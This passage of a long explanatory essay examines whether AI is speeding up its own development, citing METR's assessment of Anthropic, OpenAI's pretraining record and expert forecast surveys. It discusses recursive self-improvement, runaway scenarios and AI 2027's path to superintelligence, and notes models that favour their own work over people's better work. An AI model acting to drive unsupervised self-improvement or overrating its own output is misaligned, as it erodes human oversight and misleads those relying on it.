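Earlier technologies could spread only as fast as people adapted to them, for example by redesigning factories around the electric motor. A capable enough AI might itself work out how a company operates, reorganise its work and teach its staff. Newman raises this possibility, and adds that companies that adopt AI quickly could beat more cautious ones, as Uber did when it disregarded taxi laws. In the Persuasion interview, Yascha Mounk suggested that new companies could be designed around AI from the start, so they would have no existing processes to reorganise. *AI is not normal technology*, another reply to the essay, argues that change that starts gradually may not stay gradual.

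This reply is strongest for delays that come from a lack of skill or attention. AI could write the missing software, explain itself to new users and plan a reorganisation that would have taken managers years. The reply is weaker for delays that people impose on purpose. Regulators may require long trials, and voters may refuse to let machines make certain decisions, however well the machines make them. Narayanan and Kapoor write that many limits on AI's power are external to it, and that they should be. Their forecast therefore depends partly on people choosing to keep those limits when competitors are tempted to drop them. Newman concludes that the forecast rests on one prediction, that nobody will quickly build AI general and intelligent enough to break the pattern of past technologies, and one choice, that people will not give up supervision. There was some sign of that choice in September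 2026, when OpenAI wrote that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it was safe.

The delays also matter least inside a company that uses its own AI for research, which is where the fast scenarios begin. Slow change in offices and hospitals would not prevent runaway progress there, though a shortage of computing power could. The feedback from using AI to improve AI may also be too weak. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), estimates that it would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In *AI 2027*, too, most people still have their jobs a few months before superintelligence, so both sides expect the world to look ordinary for now.

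## Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

If a runaway starts inside AI companies, the first evidence should come from there too. Until late 2026, outsiders had little evidence besides the companies' announcements and the test scores of the models they released. In November, an outside group published what it had found in Anthropic's internal records, and OpenAI published a four-year record of how well its models predict text. Progress seems to have sped up at both companies in 2026. It is harder to say how much of the speedup was caused by AI, and harder still to say whether it will continue.

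### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published the assessment on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team amounted to about two and a half full-time people and held some 15 interviews with staff. The team also studied benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

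The main measurement behind this uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The result depends a good deal on how the benchmarks are analysed. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's alternative methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR suggested that the lower figure may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

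The figure also depends on models that the public cannot use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of 1.7 before METR added the newest models. Zvi concedes that someone looking only at released models could argue that there was one jump, with Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace.

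METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, mostly by assisting researchers rather than working alone, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. By that estimate, if Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI.

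These numbers can be compared roughly with those in *AI 2027*, but its multiplier excludes growth in computing power, which accounts for about half of ordinary progress. If that half kept its old pace while total progress doubled, the other half must have tripled, which gives a multiplier of 3. OpenBrain reaches that level in January 2027, so Anthropic would be about three months ahead of the story. But at METR's low figure of 1.3, the multiplier would be only 1.6, roughly where the story was in early 2026.

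METR's findings seem to differ at least partly from what it expected. In its report, METR says a marked acceleration would be surprising because ideas get harder to find and progress depends heavily on computing power. According to Zvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### Why twelvefold productivity is weak evidence

Anthropic's employees give much higher figures. In informal polls on the company's Slack, users of its most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. A few months earlier, they had reported about half that gain with Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR called these polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the whole company's.

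People also misjudge how much AI helps them. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the results of a 2025 METR trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each. Afterwards, they thought AI had cut their time by 20 per cent, but it had made them 19 per cent slower. AI tools have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about the present, but there is no obvious reason why people would now estimate the effect well. In May 2026, METR also criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

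Even if a twelvefold gain is accurate, the company may move only twice as fast. If experiments and training runs take up half of a project's time, doing everything else 12 times as fast makes the whole project only about 1.85 times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a stricter reading of such claims. On that reading, a fourfold gain means Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI in exchange for having all its technical employees do everything, including thinking and meetings, four times as fast. The author thought it very unlikely that the models Anthropic had at the time produced a gain that large.

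The trend in the answers might be more informative than their level. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* says that in February the median Anthropic researcher reported a twofold gain from Opus 4.6, and that the average for Mythos Preview was fourfold. If people always exaggerated by the same factor, the rise from 2 to 12 would be real. But nobody has shown that the exaggeration stays constant, and the questions and respondents may have changed.

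Counting code has similar problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer contributed eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that, if code quality has not fallen, the figure still implies that coding agents more than doubled what each researcher gets done, but others at METR disagree.

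In a common textbook formula, the effect of writing more code on research output depends on the share of a researcher's time that coding takes. The formula raises code and other work each to the power of its share of that time, then multiplies the results. If coding takes a third of the time, eight times as much code doubles the output, because the cube root of 8 is 2. With the shares of 9 to 61 per cent that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, the same increase in code multiplies output by 1.2 to 3.6.

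Controlled trials would be better evidence, but they require programmers to do some tasks without AI, which programmers have become reluctant to do. In February 2026, METR reported that developers in a new trial were holding back the tasks on which AI would help them most, in case they had to do them without it. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. A trial that leaves out such tasks will underestimate how much AI helps.

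METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a way around this: participants all get the same task and are randomly assigned an AI model. In the pilot, they had eight hours of active work to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. Those with Anthropic's newer Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

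This is the cleanest measurement so far, although it covers a single task with an easily measured result. It counts only the hours when people were actively working, so it doesn't show how much sooner a project would finish if the AI also had to run long experiments. Both groups had AI, so it measures the improvement from one model to another rather than the total benefit of AI.

### What readers cannot check

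METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public. METR could publish its broad conclusions and say when they relied on hidden material. But METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It admits that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.

The removed material includes the analysis most relevant to runaway AI progress. METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would stop progress within 12 months, but it is not confident, because its view of these obstacles changed several times as it got more information. Zvi notes that Anthropic cut the details, so someone who thinks computing power will soon hold back AI research cannot check whether METR tested that idea properly.

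Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That worry is reasonable if the speed-up is real. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

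The company's public statements have also been more cautious than its private ones. In August its public risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2. A private version called a figure above 2 plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), and METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of its indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the likely error in either. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

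METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

### OpenAI's pretraining record

OpenAI's evidence is narrower than Anthropic's, but more of it is public. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict text. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives scores for the company's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code that the models did not see in training. The score, log-perplexity, is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the text that comes next.

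GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the model gave the correct next token (a word or piece of a word) a typical probability of about 37 per cent. GPT-4 scored 0.91, or 40 per cent. The model that began solving one open mathematical problem after another scored about 0.76, or 47 per cent. Pachocki argues that new abilities appeared over the course of these seemingly small improvements, and that nobody knew in advance at which score each ability would appear.

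In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to this record for METR. The score fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at scores between 0.68 and 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about two years and nine months at the old rate but less than five months at the new one.

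The earlier line is a very slow baseline, so this doesn't mean that OpenAI's research became seven times as fast. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, despite being far more capable. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training, which the score hardly reflects.

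Part of that slowness may come from the measurement. Starting with GPT-4o, OpenAI's models divide text into tokens differently. If the new tokens were longer, each would be harder to predict, which would hide some of the progress and make the later acceleration look larger. Zvi mentions this change and the philosopher Toby Ord's related worry that the shape of the curve is an artifact. Zvi doubts that it is, and a change that came with GPT-4o could not by itself explain a break in 2026.

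Pachocki credits the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a pseudonymous comment on the forum LessWrong, explains how research and computing power could produce such a sharp acceleration. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. According to its president, Greg Brockman, the model known as Spud, which arrived around March 2026, brought together two years of research. The company could then apply these ideas in several larger training runs close together, using computing power it already had.

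gw does not say this is certainly what happened, but calls it the explanation that others have to beat. It fits the timing and needs no help from AI, so it is a better account of OpenAI's sudden bend than a feedback loop. It cannot explain Anthropic's acceleration in the same way, since METR looked at the growth of training there and ruled it out as the cause.

Pachocki also reports that AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of OpenAI's most recent models. He thinks 2027 could conceivably bring a rapid series of advances in pretraining, like the one in mathematics. He reasons that researchers have often missed simple ideas for years. AI could find many of those quickly, though someone would still have to test them.

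### An earlier speed-up that people produced

AI progress had already sped up once before these records came out. In April 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, tested whether a single straight line could describe progress since 2023 on each of four measures. It compared curves by how well they predicted results left out of the fitting. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: Epoch's capabilities index, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and the length of task that AI can complete half the time. The fourth, based on a set of unusual machine learning problems called WeirdML, did not.

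Two trend lines described progress best, one for ordinary models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. Epoch could not settle on an exact growth rate because several other curves fitted each measure almost as well.

A new training method can therefore double the pace of progress without AI having done much of the research, and someone looking only at benchmark scores might mistake this for self-improvement. METR's 80 per cent figure is an attempt to separate the two, but it is a guess based partly on evidence that readers cannot see.

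Benchmarks may also exaggerate the change. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check. In a March 2026 experiment summarised in METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the code that AI agents wrote and that passed a benchmark's automatic tests. But METR also says that Anthropic's index has sometimes risen more slowly than the real-world effects of Anthropic's models, so the index could also understate the change.

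### A faster pace and a runaway

People use "recursive self-improvement" in a weak sense and a strong one. In the weak sense, AI helps people build better AI, and the better AI helps them more. If METR is right, this is already happening at Anthropic. Nobody has shown recursive self-improvement in the strong sense, where each improvement leads to enough further improvement to keep progress accelerating without people having to add more effort or computing power.

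One year of data isn't enough to distinguish a constant speedup from a growing one. Imagine two companies that both make two years' worth of progress in the first year. In one, AI has taken over all the work it can do well, and progress continues at the same pace. In the other, the pace doubles every year. By the end of the third year, the first company has made six years' worth of progress and the second fourteen.

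Ramez Naam estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which counts against the strong form. In Yudkowsky's chain reaction, each improvement would then lead to an average of only 0.1 to 0.2 further ones, so all the later rounds together would add 11 to 25 per cent to each original improvement. METR's doubling does not refute this, because AI can make a company much faster by taking over people's work, even if the improvements it finds lead to few others. But people would eventually run out of work to hand over, and the weak feedback alone would not keep progress accelerating.

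Computing power makes the doubling harder to interpret. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the cause, but running AI assistants also takes computing power. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Zvi quotes, suggests that AI companies run their models with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do. Part of what METR credits to AI therefore also depends on spending on computing power. A runaway of the kind Eth and Davidson describe would have to continue on a fixed stock of chips, and no company has tried to do without new chips.

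McCandlish's statement is also evidence against a strong feedback loop so far. He says METR found that AI on its own cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model. But METR sees signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger part.

### What to look for in the next year

The two sides expect different results by late 2027, although nobody has agreed on exact thresholds.

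| What to measure | If the feedback is strong | If the feedback is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's benchmark index | Rises well over twice as fast as before October 2025, perhaps four times | Stays near twice the old rate or falls back |
| OpenAI's pretraining score | Falls by 0.156 a year or faster, even after the delayed research is used up | Falls more slowly once the delayed research is used up |
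| AI's part in research | AI makes the most important contributions to new models on its own | AI mainly assists people |
| Growth in computing power | Progress keeps accelerating when this growth slows | Progress slows with it |

The last row would be the most informative, because it bears directly on whether software can improve itself without more chips. It is also the least likely to produce a clear result while companies are still building data centres. For the third row, Todd has extrapolated from Anthropic's internal figures and finds that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. If people are still choosing most of the research directions in December 2027, that extrapolation will have been wrong.

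Slower progress would be harder to interpret. Some of the code in OpenAI's sample is inherently unpredictable, so the score cannot fall to zero, and nobody knows what its minimum is. Near that minimum, the score would level off even if the models were still becoming much more capable. Companies may also slow down on purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for this in September, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. If they follow through, slower progress in 2027 would be weak evidence about how strong the feedback is.

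## How forecasts of milestones have turned out, and in what order they arrived

If AI milestones arrived in a predictable order, people could use them to judge how much time was left before the singularity. Someone who knew that robots would learn to fold laundry long before AI solved famous mathematical problems could conclude from today's robots that those solutions were still far off. Since at least 2009, researchers have asked experts when they expect such milestones, and AI has now reached enough of them to check the forecasts. Forecasters have predicted test scores a year ahead fairly well, but they have done badly at predicting which tasks AI would master first.

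### What AGI researchers expected in 2009

For *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel asked 21 people at a conference on AGI in Washington in March 2009 when AI would pass the Turing test, solve problems as well as a third-grade pupil (aged eight or nine), do Nobel-quality science, and become superhuman. Seventeen of them were doing AI research. For the Turing test, the median answers were a 10 per cent chance by 2020, 50 per cent by 2040 and 90 per cent by 2075, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*.

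The respondents disagreed on the order of the first three milestones. Some thought AI would do original science before it could hold a conversation, the reverse of the order in which people learn to do them. One argued that Nobel-quality science was easier than the Turing test, because a machine taking the test has to hide its superior abilities. Another thought progress in language processing might let AI pass a third-grade exam early, without being as intelligent as a third-grade child.

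Later results have supported both arguments. Language models learned to pass exams mainly by reading text, and AI has solved famous mathematical problems while still failing at things a child can do. Whether AI has passed the Turing test depends on the rules. When people asked, the researchers told them to imagine an hour-long test, because a chatbot might get through five minutes with tricks.

*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), the journal article reporting the survey, concluded that the experts strongly disagreed about both the timing and the order of the milestones. The experts did agree that superhuman AI would come last, or at the same time as another milestone. This was easy to predict, because a machine that outdoes people at everything can also reach the other three milestones.

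The survey respondents seem to have underestimated how much money would speed up progress. When asked to imagine an extra $100 billion a year for AGI research (or $1 billion on some forms, because of a typing error), they moved their forecasts by only a few years. Many thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model that has helped solve long-open mathematical problems, OpenAI credits large investments as well as years of research.

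The sample of 21 is small, and AI Impacts points out that people who attend an AGI conference probably expect AGI sooner than most researchers do. The optimists' forecasts now look rather good, though. According to destinyland's summary on the news site Slashdot, *When Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?*, seven of the 21 expected Nobel-quality work within 20 years. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is surely an achievement of that rank.

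### A survey of 2,778 researchers

In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed a much larger and more ordinary group for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 2,778 people who had recently published in one of six leading AI conferences and journals. They offered participants $50, and 15 per cent of the people they reached responded, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Most of the questions came from two earlier rounds, which drew 352 people in 2016 and about 740 in 2022.

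The 2023 survey covered 39 tasks. Each respondent estimated when four of them would become feasible, so each task got about 250 answers. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories could get AI to do it within a year, if it wanted to. Respondents gave three dates per task, with a probability for each. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The median date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50 per cent.

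Only six tasks had medians more than ten years away. The table compares the forecasts for eleven tasks with the situation in December 2026. The date for a bestselling novel comes from an AI Impacts summary. The dates for laundry and Lego come from the 2022 round, as given in Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay that grades the first two surveys.

| Task for AI | Median date | Position in December 2026 |
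|---|---|---|
| Build a website that takes payments | 2028 or earlier | Reached; coding agents can do this |
| Fine-tune an open language model | 2028 or earlier | Reached |
| Write a song that expert listeners take for a particular artist's new one | 2028 or earlier | Unclear; AI makes complete songs, but the task requires fooling experts |
| Write a novel good enough for the New York Times bestseller list | About 2030 | No clear case |
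| Replicate a published machine learning study | 2035 | Probably reached |
| Carry out a machine learning study and write a conference paper on it | 2042 | Close, and perhaps reached |
| Routinely think up and prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2045 | Proving, yes; thinking them up, unclear |
| Solve a famous unsolved mathematical problem | 2050 | Reached in 2026 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothes-shop worker | 2027 (2022 round) | Robots fold laundry, but no clear case of matching the worker |
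| Assemble any Lego set with a general-purpose robot | 2027 (2022 round) | No clear case |
| Install the wiring in a new house | 2040 | No clear case |

### Mathematics before laundry

Solving an unsolved mathematical problem was forecast to take 27 years, the longest of all 39 tasks. The survey question gives the Millennium Prize problems as examples, and Levent Alpöge and Claude proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. The question asks for a solution "without more input from humans", so a strict grader might not count a proof that Alpöge worked on. OpenAI's solutions to 90 open problems, released in October, fit that wording better. Either way, AI completed the task about 24 years early.

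A median of 2050 still allows some chance of success by 2026, so one early arrival could be bad luck for the forecasters. But they also got the order wrong. They expected robots to be able to wire a house ten years before AI solved a famous problem, and AI to be thinking up and proving publishable theorems five years before it solved one. AI solved famous problems first, perhaps because a famous problem comes with an exact statement of what to prove, while inventing a theorem also requires judging whether anyone will find it interesting.

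The order forecast in the 2016 survey was even more wrong. Its median date for folding laundry was 2021 or 2022, and its date for proving publishable theorems was 2066.

The survey's definition of "feasible" makes the comparison less certain. The lack of excellent laundry robots in shops doesn't prove that they are infeasible, because a leading laboratory might be able to build one within a year but have other priorities. Still, companies have had good reasons to build capable household robots for years, so lack of interest is probably not the main explanation for their absence.

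Before the researchers in the 2023 survey estimated when all jobs would be automated, they each named an occupation they thought would be among the last. Computer and mathematical occupations received 91 answers, the sciences 77 and healthcare 56, perhaps because people find the difficulties of their own work easiest to imagine. The answers could still prove right, because automating a whole occupation takes more than proving theorems or writing code. But the progress in computing and mathematics in 2026 would have shocked anyone who expected it to come late, as a warning that full automation was near.

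Alexander measured how well the 2022 panel had predicted the order. The correlation between the tasks it expected AI to master soonest and the ones AI actually mastered was only 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The panel thought AI would master the video game Angry Birds first, but when Alexander wrote, AI still couldn't beat the best human players, although it could already write good school essays. His calculation covers only the first months after the survey, when ChatGPT completed several language tasks at once, so it may exaggerate how bad the panel's predictions were. The later results in mathematics also suggest that the panel predicted the order poorly.

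### Famous proofs and ordinary work

AI's success in mathematics has not carried over evenly to office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and operations, and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

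Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to recycle existing ideas and stop at their first attempt. They had trouble telling which findings mattered, and they preferred their own work to better work by people.

Epoch is one organisation judging by its own standards, so other employers might be less strict. But the weaknesses it found are mostly failures of judgement, which would matter most in a company trying to automate its research. AI had proved one of the most famous conjectures in mathematics before it could do a piece of work that Epoch would accept from its staff.

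This makes it hard to judge from any one milestone how close AGI is. In 2009, someone could reasonably have assumed that a machine able to settle the Riemann hypothesis could also do a research assistant's job, so they would have taken a proof to mean that AGI had arrived or was very close. A proof is now much weaker evidence of that, because AI can be far ahead of people in mathematics and still behind them in related work.

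### Why one survey looked accurate and the next did not

The 2016 survey seemed very accurate at first. By Alexander's count, six milestones came earlier than its median dates and six came later. Its date for a good high-school history essay was 2023, the same year he recorded for that milestone.

The 2022 survey asked the same questions of the same kind of researcher, but its forecasts were far less accurate. Nine milestones came earlier than the panel expected and none came later. AI had already reached some of them before the survey. In 2019 the poker program Pluribus had beaten professionals, including a World Series of Poker champion, but the 2022 panel didn't expect AI to be good enough to win that event until 2027. ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey, reached five more milestones that the panel had expected to take between four and ten years.

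Alexander suspects that people choose a waiting time that sounds reasonable, whatever year it is. In both surveys, respondents gave about three years for tasks that sounded easy, five to ten for medium ones, and about fifty for hard ones. Repeating the same waiting times would have made the predicted dates six years later in the second survey, while predicting fixed events would have left the dates unchanged unless respondents had learned something new. The typical date moved three years later. A panel that always answers "in seven years" will seem accurate if it happens to be asked seven years before the event.

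*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* examined 95 older predictions of when AI would arrive and found evidence that people tend to place it 15 to 25 years ahead. Experts' predictions looked no different from anyone else's.

Researchers change their forecasts when the news is dramatic enough. Between 2016 and 2022, their median date for machines that could do every task better than people moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060. Fourteen months later, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it had moved to 2047. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024, but its *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

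### Two similar questions, 69 years apart

The best evidence that these researchers had no settled view of the future is how they answered two questions that should have had almost the same answer. One was when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other was when machines could be built to do the same for every occupation. For both, respondents were told to consider what would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it.

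Jobs consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every job better and more cheaply too. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be the same as the date for tasks, or earlier. But in 2023 the median forecast was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

| Survey | Even chance of machines doing every task | Even chance of machines doing every occupation | Gap |
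|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Different people answered the two questions, so the 69-year gap doesn't mean that anyone gave inconsistent answers. But chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because the researchers assigned the questions at random, and 1,714 people answered one and 774 the other.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers to the two questions differed, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about real jobs may have made full automation seem harder. People may also have pictured physical work only when they thought about occupations, or ignored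 the instruction about adoption.

Wording alone can change the answers a lot. For the question about tasks, half the respondents gave the year by which they saw a 50 per cent chance, along with years for two other probabilities. The rest gave probabilities for years that the researchers had chosen. Answers to the first version put a 50 per cent chance 17 years away, and answers to the second put it 34 years away. Nobody knows which is more accurate, so the published figure of 2047 gives them equal weight.

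Someone who reads only one of the survey's two main results, the forecast for tasks or the one for occupations, will get a misleading picture. According to a passage reproduced in *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*, the earlier date, for tasks, has had far more publicity. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses the data and combines the two into one estimate. This avoids picking the more exciting number, but it can't show what respondents would have said after thinking harder about the question.

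Respondents also estimated how soon superintelligence would follow human-level AI. In 2023 the median respondent saw a 10 per cent chance that machines vastly better than people at every profession would exist within two years of machines that could do every task, and a 60 per cent chance within thirty years. These answers have hardly changed since 2016. They suggest that human-level AI could arrive well before the final decade begins, whereas *AI 2027* puts only months between human-level AI and superintelligence. The estimates are weak evidence for a slow takeoff, because answers to the other questions depend so much on wording.

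### Forecasters with a track record

AI researchers know a lot about AI but may have little practice at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore runs a regular panel that includes both AI experts and "superforecasters", people who have done unusually well at predicting events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the results from April and May 2026.

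The panel defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile employee in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming the panel did agree by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

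The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, and there is a 20 per cent chance that it doesn't. Someone who gave both median answers would therefore see only a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 75 per cent chance of AGI by 2065, so this person would reach even odds overall in the late 2050s.

The panel's short-term forecasts can already be checked, and one of them was much too slow. METR measures the length of the software tasks, in hours of skilled human work, that AI can complete 80 per cent of the time. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. The rise from 1.5 hours was 84 per cent of the increase that the median expert expected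 by the end of the year.

Forecasts in an earlier survey wave were also too low. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median forecast for a coding benchmark in 2026 was 14 per cent, but a model scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed.

These underestimates of coding progress give some reason to think the panel's later dates are also too late. But people who underestimate coding progress could still be right about AGI, because a model could do much longer software tasks and still fall short of good employees in hundreds of occupations, as Epoch's test suggests.

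Large numbers of amateurs have a similar record. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat a simple rule based on how often similar events had happened, but their advantage on AI questions was about 70 per cent as large as on questions in general. The AI questions may just have been harder.

Epoch AI graded another set of forecasts, which 421 people made for the end of 2025. Most had worked in AI for a fairly short time or not at all, and half expected machines to be able to do every task by 2030.

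| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended machine learning problems (1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
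| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, especially for mathematics, where the best score rose from 2 per cent when the survey opened to 24 per cent after OpenAI announced a new model. Forecasts about the world outside the laboratories were worse. Respondents expected about half the revenue the companies earned and about three times as much public concern as there was.

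Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted benchmark scores slightly less accurately than those who expected it later, though the difference could easily be chance. People can therefore agree about next year's scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Better benchmark forecasts will not settle this disagreement, because it is about what the scores mean.

### Two stories written in advance

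Surveys date milestones separately, but a scenario has to fit them together. Daniel Kokotajlo tried this in *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), a story he wrote more than a year before ChatGPT was released. He described 2022, then wrote each later year on the assumption that everything he had described so far had happened. The story ends in 2026, before AGI arrives.

He was right that chatbots would cause enormous excitement in 2023, and that companies would turn language models into assistants that could act for their users. He got the order of some events wrong. He expected AI to match expert players of Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, in 2025, but in 2022 Meta announced a program that played at a strong human level. The story is impressive for 2021, although people remember it partly because it went well, and they have forgotten many less successful forecasts from that year.

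*AI 2027* continues the experiment and includes numerical predictions that can be graded. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that progress on these measures had been about 65 per cent as fast as in the story. In July, after more data arrived, they raised the preliminary figure to about 75 per cent. They judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on schedule, including the prediction that AI agents would impress people in demonstrations but struggle to find many users.

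Progress differed widely across the measures behind the overall figure. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85 per cent on a test of fixing software problems by mid-2025, and the best actual score was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI reached a value of $500 billion four months later than in the story, but its yearly revenue rate was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. AI's contribution to research speed was behind the forecast, mainly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start of 2025.

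The answer also depends on how the team combines the results. Averaging by category gives 58 to 66 per cent, depending on the method. Treating every prediction separately gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent, but Lifland and Kokotajlo consider this less informative. The length of coding tasks grew 66 per cent as fast as predicted by the curve they originally published, which contained an error, and 104 per cent as fast as predicted by the curve their model should have produced. They graded their own predictions, but they have published their spreadsheet so that readers can check the calculations.

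At 65 to 75 per cent of its pace, the story would end only about a year to a year and a half later. It came out in April 2025 and reaches superintelligence 32 months later, in December 2027. At 65 per cent of that pace, superintelligence would take 49 months and arrive in mid-2029. At 75 per cent, it would take 43 months and arrive near the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down. When they allowed for this in February, the date moved from mid-2029 to mid-2030.

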